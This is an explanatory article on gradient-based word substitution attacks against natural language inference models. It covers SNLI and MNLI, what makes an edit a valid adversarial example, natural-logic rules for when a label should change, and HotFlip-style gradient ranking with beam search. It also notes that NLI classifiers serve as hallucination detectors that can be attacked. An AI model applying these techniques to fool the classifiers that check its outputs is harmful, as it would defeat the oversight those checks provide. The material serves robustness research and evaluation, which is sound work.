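# Gradient-based word substitution attacks on natural language inference models

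## The entailment task and what counts as an attack

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of classifying how one sentence, the hypothesis, relates to another, the premise, which is assumed to be true. A model labels the pair entailment if the hypothesis must then be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise doesn't determine which. Models trained for this task score well on standard tests, but replacing one word can change their answer, sometimes when no careful reader would judge the pair differently. A gradient-based word substitution attack finds such words by using the model's derivatives to estimate which replacement will change the prediction most, so the attacker doesn't have to run the model on every word in the vocabulary.

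### The task and its two main datasets

Given the premise "Two dogs are running through a field," the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" has the label entailment, because dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the premise doesn't establish whether the dogs are puppies or whether there is a stick. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is a contradiction, because the dogs cannot run and sit at the same time.

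The example comes from the instructions given to crowd workers for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. The premises are captions of photographs. About 2,500 workers, who saw the captions but not the photographs, wrote one hypothesis per label for each caption. The corpus has 570,152 pairs, including 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. The average premise has 14.1 tokens and the average hypothesis has 8.3, so a single word is a sizeable part of the model's input.

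The labels assume that both sentences describe the same scene, a convention that matters a good deal for word substitution. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by adopting the convention, which lets a reader assume that the dogs in the premise are the pets in the hypothesis. Without that assumption, the couch example would be neutral.

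Photo captions cover a narrow range of English. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) therefore introduced a second corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, collected in much the same way but from ten genres of speech and writing. It has about 433,000 pairs, and its premises are longer, averaging 22.3 tokens. The training data covers only five genres: fiction, government documents, the magazine Slate, telephone conversations and travel guides. Test pairs from these genres make up the *matched* set. The *mismatched* set draws on the other five, among them face-to-face conversation, fundraising letters and the 9/11 Commission's report, and so measures how well a model handles kinds of text absent from its training data.

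### From sentence pair to predicted label

Most of the models that researchers attack in this field are transformers, neural networks that update each token's representation at each layer using the representations of the other tokens. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) established the usual way to apply them to sentence pairs. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. The premise and hypothesis enter as one sequence, with a special classification token at the front and a separator token between them. The model looks up each token's embedding, a learned vector, and adds one vector for the token's position and another for the sentence it belongs to.

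These sums pass through the model's layers, of which the smaller version of BERT has twelve. Every position can draw on every other, so "couch" in the hypothesis can interact with "field" in the premise. The final vector at the classification token, which has 768 numbers, represents the whole pair. Multiplying it by a weight matrix with one row per label gives three raw scores, called logits, and the model predicts the label with the largest logit.

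The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the logits for entailment, neutral and contradiction are 3.1, 0.4 and −1.2, the probabilities are about 93%, 6% and 1%. An attacker who wants a different label only has to make one of the other logits larger than the entailment logit, so the probability of entailment can stay well above zero.

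BERT first learns general patterns of English by predicting hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on labelled NLI pairs then adjusts all its parameters, of which only the final weight matrix was not pretrained. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses two layers in place of this matrix. The smaller BERT, with 110 million parameters, reached 84.6% accuracy on MNLI's matched test set and 83.4% on the mismatched one. The larger BERT reached 86.7% and 85.9%.

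### The gradient at a word

The loss measures how badly the model does on an example. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so it is near zero when the model is confidently right and grows as that probability falls. Training computes how the loss would change with each of the model's parameters and adjusts them to reduce it. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the embedding of a token in the input.

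The result, the gradient, is a vector of the same length as the embedding. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if the matching coordinate of the embedding grew slightly. Imagine embeddings with only two coordinates and a gradient of (0.5, −2). Raising the first coordinate by 0.1 would add about 0.05 to the loss, and raising the second by 0.1 would take away about 0.2. Someone who wants the model to fail should push the second coordinate down. In general, if e is the embedding, g the gradient and δ a small change, then

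L(e + δ) ≈ L(e) + g · δ.

One backward pass through the network yields such a vector for every token at once.

The approximation holds only near the starting point, and another word's embedding may lie a long way off. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, put a bound on the error that this can cause. If M holds upper limits on the first derivatives of a model's outputs, and T upper limits on the second derivatives, then a change δ in the input moves output i by at most

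Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|.

The gradient describes the first sum. The second comes from curvature, meaning the change in the gradient along the step. Doubling the step doubles the first sum and quadruples the second. The inequality serves a defense that trains models to keep both sums small, but it also shows why an attacker cannot rely on the gradient alone. The gradient gives an estimate that takes little compute, and the attacker can check it by running the model on the edited sentence.

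### What makes an example adversarial

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, whose attack GBDA optimises a probability distribution over words, give a definition that most of the field would recognise. Let x be an input with correct label y, here a premise together with a hypothesis, and let f be the model. An edited input x′ is an adversarial example if

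f(x) = y,  f(x′) ≠ y,  and  ρ(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where ρ measures how far apart two inputs are and ε is a small limit. So the model is right on x and gives some other label on x′, and the two inputs are close.

The definition depends most on the third condition, where ρ stands in for the assumption that x′ is close enough to x for a human reader to give the same answer to both. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) states explicitly that the definition rests on this assumption. Where it fails, a good model may be right to output f(x′) ≠ y. It can easily fail in NLI, where changing one word can change the correct label as well as the prediction. For example, "A couple drinking wine" does not entail "A couple drinking champagne", a pair from *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018).

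A *flip* is any change in the predicted label after an edit. A *valid attack example* is an edited pair whose correct label is unchanged but whose predicted label has gone from right to wrong. An attack algorithm can detect flips by itself, but establishing that an example is valid takes some judgement about meaning.

Carlini and colleagues note that some papers don't require the model to be right on x, and count any x′ that the model labels differently from x as an attack. For a model with 84.6% accuracy, that would include the roughly 15 in every 100 pairs that the model got wrong from the start, where changing the label may well correct the error.

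The phrase "a human reader" is also a problem, because annotators of these corpora often disagree. In both SNLI and MNLI, five people labelled each test pair and the majority decided the label, but all five agreed on only about 58% of the pairs checked. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) examined 40 MNLI predictions by the large language model Llama 3.1 405B that did not match the dataset's labels, and found some room for interpretation in every one. In one case, 31 of 100 annotators chose the model's label. For a pair like that, it is unclear what it means to say that a person's answer would not change, so a flipped prediction is weak evidence of a fault. Attacks are most informative on pairs whose labels people agree on both before and after the edit.

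### Why text is harder than images

The definition comes from research on images, where it works fairly well. An attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see and can follow the gradient in tiny steps. Neither is possible when the attacker substitutes words.

Words are discrete, so an attacker cannot change "dogs" by one per cent in the direction of "cats". A gradient exists for the embedding of "dogs", but a small step along it generally lands on a point that is not the embedding of any word, and the attacker still has to produce a sentence. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) add in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that replacing every word with a near neighbour in embedding space is not equivalent to changing every pixel of an image slightly. The neighbours may not fit the grammar of the sentence, and a reader will notice if they don't.

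The other difficulty is defining the distance ρ. For images, attackers commonly use the largest change to any single pixel or the straight-line distance between the two images. For text, counting edited tokens is easy but badly misleading because, as Guo and colleagues point out, inserting "not" edits only one token and can reverse a sentence. A more common choice is to give each word a list of permitted synonyms. Bouri and colleagues take a word's nearest neighbours within a fixed distance in embedding space, and count x′ as close if every word in it is either the original or on the original's list. This definition is precise but can still allow many variants. With eight synonyms for each word of an eight-word hypothesis, there are 64 ways to change one word, and about 43 million variants if any number of words may change.

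Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, argue that the search for a single measure is misguided, since two different texts are never indistinguishable in the way two images can be. They propose that researchers state which of four constraints each attack respects. These constraints require an edit to preserve meaning, avoid grammatical errors, keep most of the characters, or raise no suspicion of tampering. An edit can meet one constraint and violate another. For example, changing Shakespeare's "Shall I" to "Am I gonna" preserves the meaning but makes the tampering obvious.

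The lack of agreement has made attacks hard to compare. TextFooler, a synonym attack, had a higher reported success rate than the earlier attack of Alzantot and colleagues, but this was because it accepted looser synonyms, not because it had a better search method. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, the older search method did better.

In NLI, a word substitution only has to preserve the relation between the two sentences, so even a perfect measure of sameness of meaning would be stricter than the task requires. If "couch" becomes "bench" in the dog example, the hypothesis changes meaning but still contradicts the premise.

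### What the attacker has to know

A *white-box* attack uses the model's parameters and gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the term more broadly in its taxonomy of attacks to include knowledge of the training data, but the parameters are what matter for word substitution. An attacker without gradients would need to run the model 240,000 times to try all 30,000 tokens at each of eight positions, whereas one backward pass gives a rough estimate of each substitution's effect.

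A *score-based black-box* attack requires only that the attacker can submit text and read the model's probabilities or logits. The attacker tries edits and keeps those that lower the probability of the correct label. Alzantot and colleagues used this method on SNLI. For the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line", their model predicted with 86% confidence that the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line" followed. When "racer" replaced "runner" in the hypothesis, the prediction changed to contradiction, with 43% confidence. Someone who doubts that every such runner is in a race might label the new pair neutral, but contradiction is wrong on any reading.

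In a *transfer* attack, the attacker builds examples on a different model they have full access to, then tries them on the target, hoping that both models make the same mistakes, as they often do. The attacker never needs the target's parameters or scores. The transfer version of GBDA keeps sampling candidate sentences from the distribution it found on the first model until the target misclassifies one, so it needs only the target's predicted label.

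### Why evaluators attack their own models

White-box access is unrealistic for attackers of many deployed systems. NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks. It also cites a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages in which the real attackers cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation.

The assumption is less far-fetched for NLI models. Developers of large language models had mostly stopped reporting NLI scores by 2024, as Madaan and colleagues observe, but small NLI classifiers are used to check what the large models write. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect fabricated content, includes a detector that by default uses a classifier fine-tuned on MNLI. Anyone can download this classifier and compute its gradients. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar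 and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system that splits a response into separate claims and tests each as a hypothesis against passages of the source. HallDetect flags the whole response if, for any claim, the strongest evidence of contradiction matches or outweighs the strongest evidence of entailment, so a single oversensitive judgement could cause it to flag an accurate response.

Attacks can be useful even where no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, whereas a search for failures might find it. They also see attacks as a way to measure the gap between machine and human judgement, which ordinary accuracy can hide. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) wanted designers to use attacks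 to compare classifiers before choosing one.

White-box attacks suit these purposes because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge should also withstand one who knows less, while the reverse does not hold. This inference is reliable only if the attack is strong. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that accuracy under a white-box attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, since the search may have missed damaging edits. There is a considerable chance of missing some in text, because the gradient approximates the effect of a small step and every word swap is a large one.

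## When a one-word change should change the label

Since a one-word edit can change the correct label, the prediction, both or neither, an edit to a pair that the model had right has one of four outcomes:

| | Correct label unchanged | Correct label changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Prediction unchanged** | correct stability | overstability |
| **Prediction changed** | oversensitivity | correct change |

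Only edits in the oversensitivity cell are valid attack examples. A correct change also flips the prediction, so a program that only counts flips would record correct model behavior as a successful attack. Because the task has three labels, a "correct change" can still produce the wrong label. For example, an edit might turn an entailment into a contradiction while the prediction moves to neutral.

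Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, give an example of overstability. Replacing "Tesla" with "Tadakatsu" and "1880" with "1881" in "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" changes the claim, and a model that treats the two sentences alike is overstable.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, call the two errors fickle and obstinate. Starting from an input the model labels correctly, a fickle example changes the model's prediction but not the correct label, while an obstinate example changes the correct label but not the prediction. In one of their obstinate examples, from MNLI, the premise is that employers are still driving, and BERT correctly predicted that it entails "Employers have continued to operate motor vehicles". Replacing "Employers" with "employee" removes the entailment, but BERT still predicted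 it with 99.5% confidence.

In tests on BERT, synonym swaps changed the model's prediction on 37% of pairs, and replacing a single word with an antonym left the prediction unchanged on 57%. After training designed to resist synonym swaps, the first figure fell to 11% but the second rose to 63%. Overstability, or keeping the same prediction when the label should change, is therefore a separate fault. An attack called GradObstinate uses gradients to look for it.

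Both percentages depend on the assumption that synonyms preserve the correct label and antonyms change it. Chen, Ji and Evans give a counterexample. "The weather is great, we should go out and have fun" entails "we should have some outdoor activities", and it still does if "great" is changed to "bad". A model that keeps predicting entailment is right, but its prediction counts as a failure under the antonym attack.

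### Rules for replacing a word

Natural logic offers a more careful way to predict the correct label. It works on the words of a sentence without translating them into formal symbols. In *An extended model of natural logic* (MacCartney and Manning, 2009), a word stands for the set of things it applies to. Synonyms such as "couch" and "sofa" have the same set. A more general word has a larger set that contains the original word's set, and a more specific word has a smaller set inside it. Mutually exclusive alternatives such as "cat" and "dog" have sets that don't overlap. Most antonyms belong with these alternatives because they also leave other possibilities open. Soup, for example, can be neither hot nor cold.

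Sentences work the same way if each stands for the set of situations in which it is true. A premise entails a hypothesis when its set lies inside the hypothesis's set, and contradicts it when the two don't overlap. Otherwise the pair is neutral. The effect of an edit follows from this picture:

- Making the hypothesis more general preserves entailment but can undo a contradiction.
- Making the hypothesis more specific preserves contradiction but can undo an entailment.
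- Making the premise more specific preserves both entailment and contradiction.
- Making the premise more general can undo either, but a neutral pair stays neutral.

For example, the premise "The young woman is walking two dogs in the park" entails the hypothesis "The young woman is walking two dogs". The table gives the correct label after replacing one word in only one of the sentences.

| Replacement | Kind | In the hypothesis | In the premise |
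|---|---|---|---|
| dogs → pooches | synonym | entailment | entailment |
| dogs → animals | more general | entailment | neutral |
| dogs → poodles | more specific | neutral | entailment |
| young → old | antonym | contradiction | contradiction |
| dogs → cats | exclusive alternative | contradiction | contradiction |

In the last row, the original premise contradicts a hypothesis containing "two cats". Replacing "cats" with "animals" changes the correct label to entailment, since two dogs are two animals. A more general word did not change the label when the pair was an entailment, but here it does. "Felines" is also more general than "cats", but it still excludes dogs, so the pair remains a contradiction, as it does with the more specific "kittens". Another alternative can have either effect, since "rabbits" keeps the contradiction and "dogs" removes it.

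Whether replacing a word with a more general one preserves the label depends on the original label and on whether the word is in the premise or the hypothesis. An attacker who wants valid examples therefore can't use the same list of label-preserving replacements for every pair.

### Negation, quantifiers and the limits of a dictionary

Whether the label should change also depends on the rest of the sentence. "The woman isn't walking a dog" entails "The woman isn't walking a poodle" but not "The woman isn't walking an animal". Under "not", replacing a word in the hypothesis with a more specific one preserves entailment. Mutually exclusive words also stop excluding each other when negated. No wine is both French and German, but an Italian wine is neither, so "not French" and "not German" are compatible.

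A sentence with "every" entails the same sentence with a more specific subject or a more general verb phrase. For example, "Every dog is barking" entails both "Every poodle is barking" and "Every dog is making a noise". With "no", the entailment holds when either the subject or the verb phrase is made more specific. With "most", it isn't guaranteed when the subject is made more specific or more general. For example, "Most humans talk" doesn't settle whether most animals do.

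Two reversals cancel out. MacCartney and Manning's example is "Nobody can enter without pants", which entails "Nobody can enter without clothes". "Clothes" is more general than "pants", and "without" reverses the direction of entailment between them, but "nobody" reverses it back. A program that applies the rules therefore has to work out the structure of the sentence as well as look up the word.

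The lookup can also go wrong. Skiing plausibly rules out sleeping but not talking, and a dictionary may list neither fact. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues measured the problem for antonyms in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018). They took sentences from MNLI, replaced an adjective or noun with an antonym from WordNet, a database of relations between words, and paired each new sentence with the original. "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" contradict each other, as intended. But when three annotators checked 100 of the pairs, at least two agreed that the sentences contradicted each other in only 86. Metaphors and words with several senses caused some of the failures. Still, the models of that time scored between 4% and 36% on the full test, far worse than faulty labels could explain.

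### The same-event convention

Under natural logic alone, replacing "dogs" with "cats" in the example should not produce a contradiction, because the woman could be walking two dogs and two cats. MacCartney and Manning treat "eats cats" and "eats dogs" as independent for this reason, as they do "someone was early" and "someone was late". The label in the table comes from SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event.

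Bowman and colleagues saw problems both with and without the convention that the two sentences describe the same event. Without it, only broad general statements could contradict each other, so a corpus of photo captions would have almost no contradictions. With it, "Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court" contradicts "I had a sandwich for lunch today", because one event can't be both. Such results are rarer with captions, because a worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can assume that the dog is the most prominent thing in the photo, and probably the only one, and can write a contradiction about that dog.

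Williams and colleagues extended the convention to other kinds of text and were surprised to find that, after some trial and error with the instructions, confusion was not a major problem.

The convention causes more trouble when models trained on these labels are used on sentences that may be unrelated. In *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) discuss an SNLI pair in which one sentence describes a race car starting up in front of a crowd and the other describes a man driving down a lonely road. All five annotators chose contradiction, though the pair would probably be neutral if the sentences could describe different roads. To see what models learn from such labels, Chen and colleagues paired factual claims with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and labelled 1,143 pairs by hand, of which 905 were neutral. The model predicted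 contradiction for one pair in which the claim is that Wales has a region rich in coal and the retrieved sentence is about rare-earth deposits.

A T5 model recognised only 22% of the neutral pairs when trained on SNLI alone, and 54% when trained on five datasets. Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a general-purpose language model from Google, recognised 90%, but only 37% of its contradiction predictions were correct. These figures overstate how often such errors occur in practice, because the test includes only pairs for which an earlier NLI model had predicted entailment or contradiction.

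We can't judge whether a word substitution is valid without first choosing a labeling convention. If an attack replaces "dogs" with "cats" and the prediction moves from entailment to contradiction, the new prediction is correct under SNLI's convention. Without that convention, the new pair is neutral, so that prediction is wrong.

### Breaking NLI

Glockner and colleagues built a test set, usually called Breaking NLI, to find out whether models had learned simple relations between words. Each premise comes from SNLI's training data, and the hypothesis is the same sentence with one word, or occasionally a short phrase, replaced. Synonyms and more general words were meant to produce entailments, while antonyms and mutually exclusive words were meant to produce contradictions. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" contradicts "The man is holding an electric guitar".

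Every replacement word occurs in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar vocabulary can't explain a failure. A filter removed hypotheses in which the new word formed a rare combination with the word next to it, as when "Syria" replaces "Jordan" in a sentence about Michael Jordan. Three crowd workers then judged whether the sentences in each pair described the same event, whether the hypothesis added information, and whether it was incorrect or ungrammatical. A pair was discarded if any worker reported a language error, and a majority vote on the other answers decided the label. Of the 8,193 pairs that remained, 7,164 were contradictions, 982 entailments and 47 neutral.

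| Model | SNLI test set | Breaking NLI | Breaking NLI after adding MNLI to the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 51.9% | 65.8% |
| Residual-Stacked-Encoder | 86.0% | 62.2% | 68.2% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| KIM | 88.6% | 83.5% | – |
| WordNet rules | – | 85.8% | – |

The first three models are neural networks that predate BERT. KIM extends ESIM with relations from WordNet, and the last row shows a simple program that looks up the two words in WordNet and applies rules much like those above. KIM beats ESIM by less than one point on SNLI but by about 18 points on Breaking NLI, which suggests that SNLI's test set hardly measures this kind of knowledge.

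The overall scores need careful reading because 87% of the pairs are contradictions, so a program that always answered "contradiction" would score higher than every entry in the table. For this reason, Glockner and colleagues recommend the set only as a supplement to the ordinary test. The neural models' errors were mostly failures to notice that one word had turned a repetition of the premise into a contradiction, which is closer to overstability than to the oversensitivity that attackers look for.

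Accuracy varied widely with the type of word. ESIM was right on 96% of colour swaps but only 21% of swaps between ordinals such as "fifth" and "16th", and 3% of swaps between planets. Its accuracy was 40% when the two words had never appeared in the training data as part of a contradiction, and above 98% when they had at least 100 times. The accuracy of Decomposable Attention, whose embeddings stay fixed during training, fell from 46% on the mutually exclusive words with the least similar embeddings to 20% on those with the most similar. This is a problem for attacks that treat a word's nearest neighbours in embedding space as its synonyms, because the neighbours can include words that contradict it.

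These results are out of date. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) reported accuracy of 92.2% for the smaller BERT and 94.2% for the larger one, both fine-tuned on MNLI. MT-DNN, a version of BERT with further training on nine language tasks, reached 94.8%. Models had therefore reached human accuracy, which Glockner and colleagues had estimated at 94.1%, within about a year.

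### Choosing the correct label before the edit

An attack can use natural logic to work out the correct label of an edited pair in advance. *NatLogAttack* (Zheng and Zhu, 2023) does this, editing only the hypothesis and only in pairs that the model already labels correctly. The attacker chooses a target label, and the program lists the relations between the old and new hypotheses that should produce it. A parser identifies how each position in the sentence affects those relations. For example, a position under "not" reverses them. The program then looks up suitable words in WordNet. It can also insert or delete phrases, so not all its edits are single-word replacements.

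A language model ranks the candidates by how natural they seem, and the program tries up to 100 of them on the target model. If none succeeds, it starts again from the candidate that most lowered the target model's confidence in the correct label, with a limit of 500 attempts. The method needs the target model's probabilities but not its gradients. A gradient-based search could use the same rules to decide which words to consider.

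NatLogAttack replaces a hypothesis with an equivalent or more specific one to preserve both contradiction and neutral labels, but this rule is sound only for contradictions. The premise about the woman and two dogs is neutral towards "The young woman is walking her pets", since the dogs may not be hers. Changing "pets" to the more specific "cats" produces a contradiction. NatLogAttack also tries to create neutral pairs by making an entailed hypothesis more specific, which is unreliable because the new hypothesis may still be entailed. For example, the premise entails both "The young woman is walking two animals" and the more specific "The young woman is walking two dogs".

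Zheng and Zhu therefore had at least three crowd workers label each generated example, and counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong and most workers chose the intended label. By this measure, their label-preserving attacks on BERT succeeded on 35.7% of pairs from SNLI, which is based on ordinary captions, compared with 34.5% for TextFooler, the best of five rival attacks. The logic gave a larger lead, 56.9% to 47.3%, on MED, a dataset that tests this kind of reasoning about general and specific words.

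They also ran attacks meant to change the correct label, in which a model fails if its prediction doesn't change to match. On SNLI, these attacks succeeded against BERT in 38% of attempts to turn entailment into contradiction and 58% of attempts to turn it into neutral. Successful attacks needed between one and three queries on average, compared with about 43 when the label was meant to stay the same. One edit changed "some soda" to "some alcohol" in a hypothesis about aliens drinking coke, and RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, still predicted entailment.

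### Pairs that people revised

People can make edits that no table of word relations would suggest. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) gave crowd workers 2,500 SNLI pairs and asked them to revise one sentence in each so that a different label applied, without unnecessary changes. Workers revised the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels, and separately did the same for the premise. Other workers checked the results, and about 9% of the data failed, leaving 9,064 revised pairs.

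Many revisions are longer than a word, but some of the shortest follow the rules closely. The premise "An elderly woman in a crowd" entails that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral, as the rule for a more general premise allows. In another pair, the premise describes a lady with a baby and four other children, which contradicts the hypothesis "The lady has three children". Replacing "three" with the vaguer "many" changes the label to entailment.

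Other revisions depend on knowledge of the world. People usually put grills outside, so a young man laughing in front of a grill is presumably outside, and the hypothesis "A man is outside" is labeled entailment. When a worker changed "grill" to "chair", the label became neutral. An object cannot be both a grill and a chair, but neither word contradicts the hypothesis.

BERT, fine-tuned on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on the original test pairs, 74.3% on those with revised hypotheses and 54.3% on those with revised premises. It probably did worse on revised premises than on revised hypotheses partly because models can often guess an SNLI label from the hypothesis alone. Kaushik and colleagues trained an older kind of network on hypotheses without their premises, and it scored 69% on the original pairs but 15%, well below chance, on those with revised premises. Revising the premise changed the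 correct label but not the network's input, so every answer that had been right became wrong.

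## Ranking replacement words by gradient

Crowd workers can revise a few thousand pairs by hand, but finding the word most likely to mislead a particular model means comparing tens of thousands of candidates. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) showed how to estimate the effect of every possible replacement from a single gradient computation. They designed the method to attack a classifier that reads news stories one character at a time, but the same calculation works for whole words. In a story about a South African township, for example, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the classifier's prediction from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence.

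### The estimate

Let a be the word now at some position, e_a its embedding, and g the gradient of the loss with respect to that embedding. Replacing a with another word b changes the embedding by e_b − e_a. Using this difference as the change δ in the linear approximation gives

L(b) − L(a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g,

where L(a) and L(b) are the losses with each word in place. The larger the result, the more the replacement should hurt the model.

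Ebrahimi and colleagues derived the estimate in a slightly different form. They represented a token as a one-hot vector x, which has one entry for each vocabulary item, with a 1 for the current token and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b subtracts 1 from a's entry and adds 1 to b's, so the loss should change by about ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a. Multiplying a one-hot vector by the embedding table selects one row, so ∂L/∂x_b equals e_b · g and the two forms agree.

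The embeddings in the formula come from the model's lookup table, not its later layers, where a word's vector depends on its neighbours. The estimate still accounts for context because, as Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues (2019) point out in *AllenNLP Interpret*, the gradient has passed back through those layers. The vectors that BERT adds for position and sentence are the same before and after the replacement, so they cancel.

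At any one position, e_a · g is the same for every candidate, so ranking the candidates only requires e_b · g. *CamoDocs* (2026), which describes an attack that plants misleading documents for language models to retrieve, uses this shortcut. The shortcut doesn't work for comparing candidates at different positions, because e_a · g changes from one position to the next.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as contradiction for an entailment example, can compute the loss for that label instead and choose the replacement expected to lower it most. Wallace and colleagues added this targeted version to their toolkit, which can also attack entailment models.

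### An example with two coordinates

Suppose that embeddings have only two coordinates, the current word a is at (1, 0), and the gradient there is (0.5, −1.0). The attacker has three candidates:

| Candidate | Embedding | Change from a | Estimated change in loss | Cosine similarity to a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | (0.6, −0.8) | (−0.4, −0.8) | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| c | (0.9, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0.1) | −0.15 | 0.99 |
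| d | (0.85, −0.5) | (−0.15, −0.5) | 0.425 | 0.86 |

For b, the estimate is (−0.4)(0.5) + (−0.8)(−1.0) = 0.6, the highest of the three. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths, and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. If the attacker requires a cosine similarity above 0.8, as HotFlip does for words, b is excluded and the attacker chooses d. Candidate c is the most similar to a, but substituting it should make the model more confident in the correct label.

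### Why the top-ranked word may not be the best

The estimate assumes that the gradient is constant between a and the new word. Suppose the loss curves along the second coordinate, with a second derivative of −2. This adds ½ × (−2) × (−0.8)² = −0.64 to the estimate for b and −0.25 to the estimate for d. The actual changes in loss are then −0.04 for b and 0.175 for d, so b, the word with the highest estimate, would slightly lower the loss.

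The attacker has to run the model on the edited pair to find out whether the prediction changes, because even an accurate estimate of the increase in loss doesn't show that it will. For example, if the model gives the correct label a probability of 93%, raising the loss by 0.425 lowers that probability to about 60%, and the prediction stays the same.

Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, measured the ranking's accuracy in attacks on models that retrieve documents. The best replacement ranked first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, used the gradient estimate to look for prompts that strongly activate particular features inside Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They sampled from the 1,024 top-ranked tokens and found improvements almost equally often at every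 rank, although the largest were concentrated near the top. Neither experiment involved NLI, where the figures could differ, but both suggest that an attacker should test a fairly long shortlist and not rely on the top word. The attack in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) computes the real loss for the 50 top-ranked candidates at each position.

Another remedy is to improve the estimate by averaging the gradients at several random words instead of using only the gradient at the current one. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, where they searched for prompts that make a language model produce a given phrase. They suspected that a single gradient gives little information about distant words. Among three-token phrases for which at least one method found a prompt, their method succeeded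 58% of the time on GPT-2, compared with 29% for a similar method that used one gradient.

### The cost of a search

Suppose a pair has 20 tokens that the attacker may change, and the model has BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Trying every replacement takes 20 × 30,521, or about 610,000, forward passes. The gradient method takes one forward pass, one backward pass and a multiplication of the embedding table by the 20 gradients. With 768 numbers in each embedding, that comes to about 470 million multiplications, fewer than BERT needs for one forward pass. Checking the top 50 candidates at each of the 20 positions adds 1,000 forward passes, so the total is still about 600 times smaller than for an exhaustive search.

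Many of the 30,522 tokens are punctuation marks or pieces of words, so a word substitution attack has to exclude them. A word that BERT splits into several tokens has no single embedding, so the attacker can't rank it this way.

Su and colleagues found that spreading the checks across positions can also raise the success rate. In the version of HotFlip they studied, the attacker picks a position at random and checks the 150 top-ranked tokens there. They instead checked the top five tokens at each of 30 positions, then the next five at each position if none of those helped. Against one retrieval model, this raised the success rate by 15 percentage points on one dataset and 17 on another.

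### Changing several words with beam search

An attacker could make several top-ranked replacements at once, but each estimate assumes that the rest of the text stays the same. Ebrahimi and colleagues did this only when generating training examples, where speed mattered most. For attacks, they used beam search, which makes edits one at a time and keeps several partly edited texts at each step. The number of texts kept is the beam width.

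With a width of 10 and a limit of two edits, the attacker ranks all single replacements in the original pair and keeps the best 10. Next, the attacker computes new gradients for each of these 10 edited pairs, ranks the possible second edits, and again keeps the 10 best results. The score of a sequence of edits is the sum of the estimates:

score(c₁, c₂) = Δ(c₁ | x₀) + Δ(c₂ | x₁),

where x₀ is the original pair, x₁ is the pair after edit c₁, and Δ is the estimated change in loss. This search takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes, plus 10 forward passes to check the final pairs. Computing the exact loss for every candidate at both steps would take more than six million forward passes.

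Greedy search is beam search with a width of one. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, note that a greedy search can miss edits that work only together, such as a double negative. A wider beam helps only if one of the two edits ranks high enough by itself to be kept after the first step.

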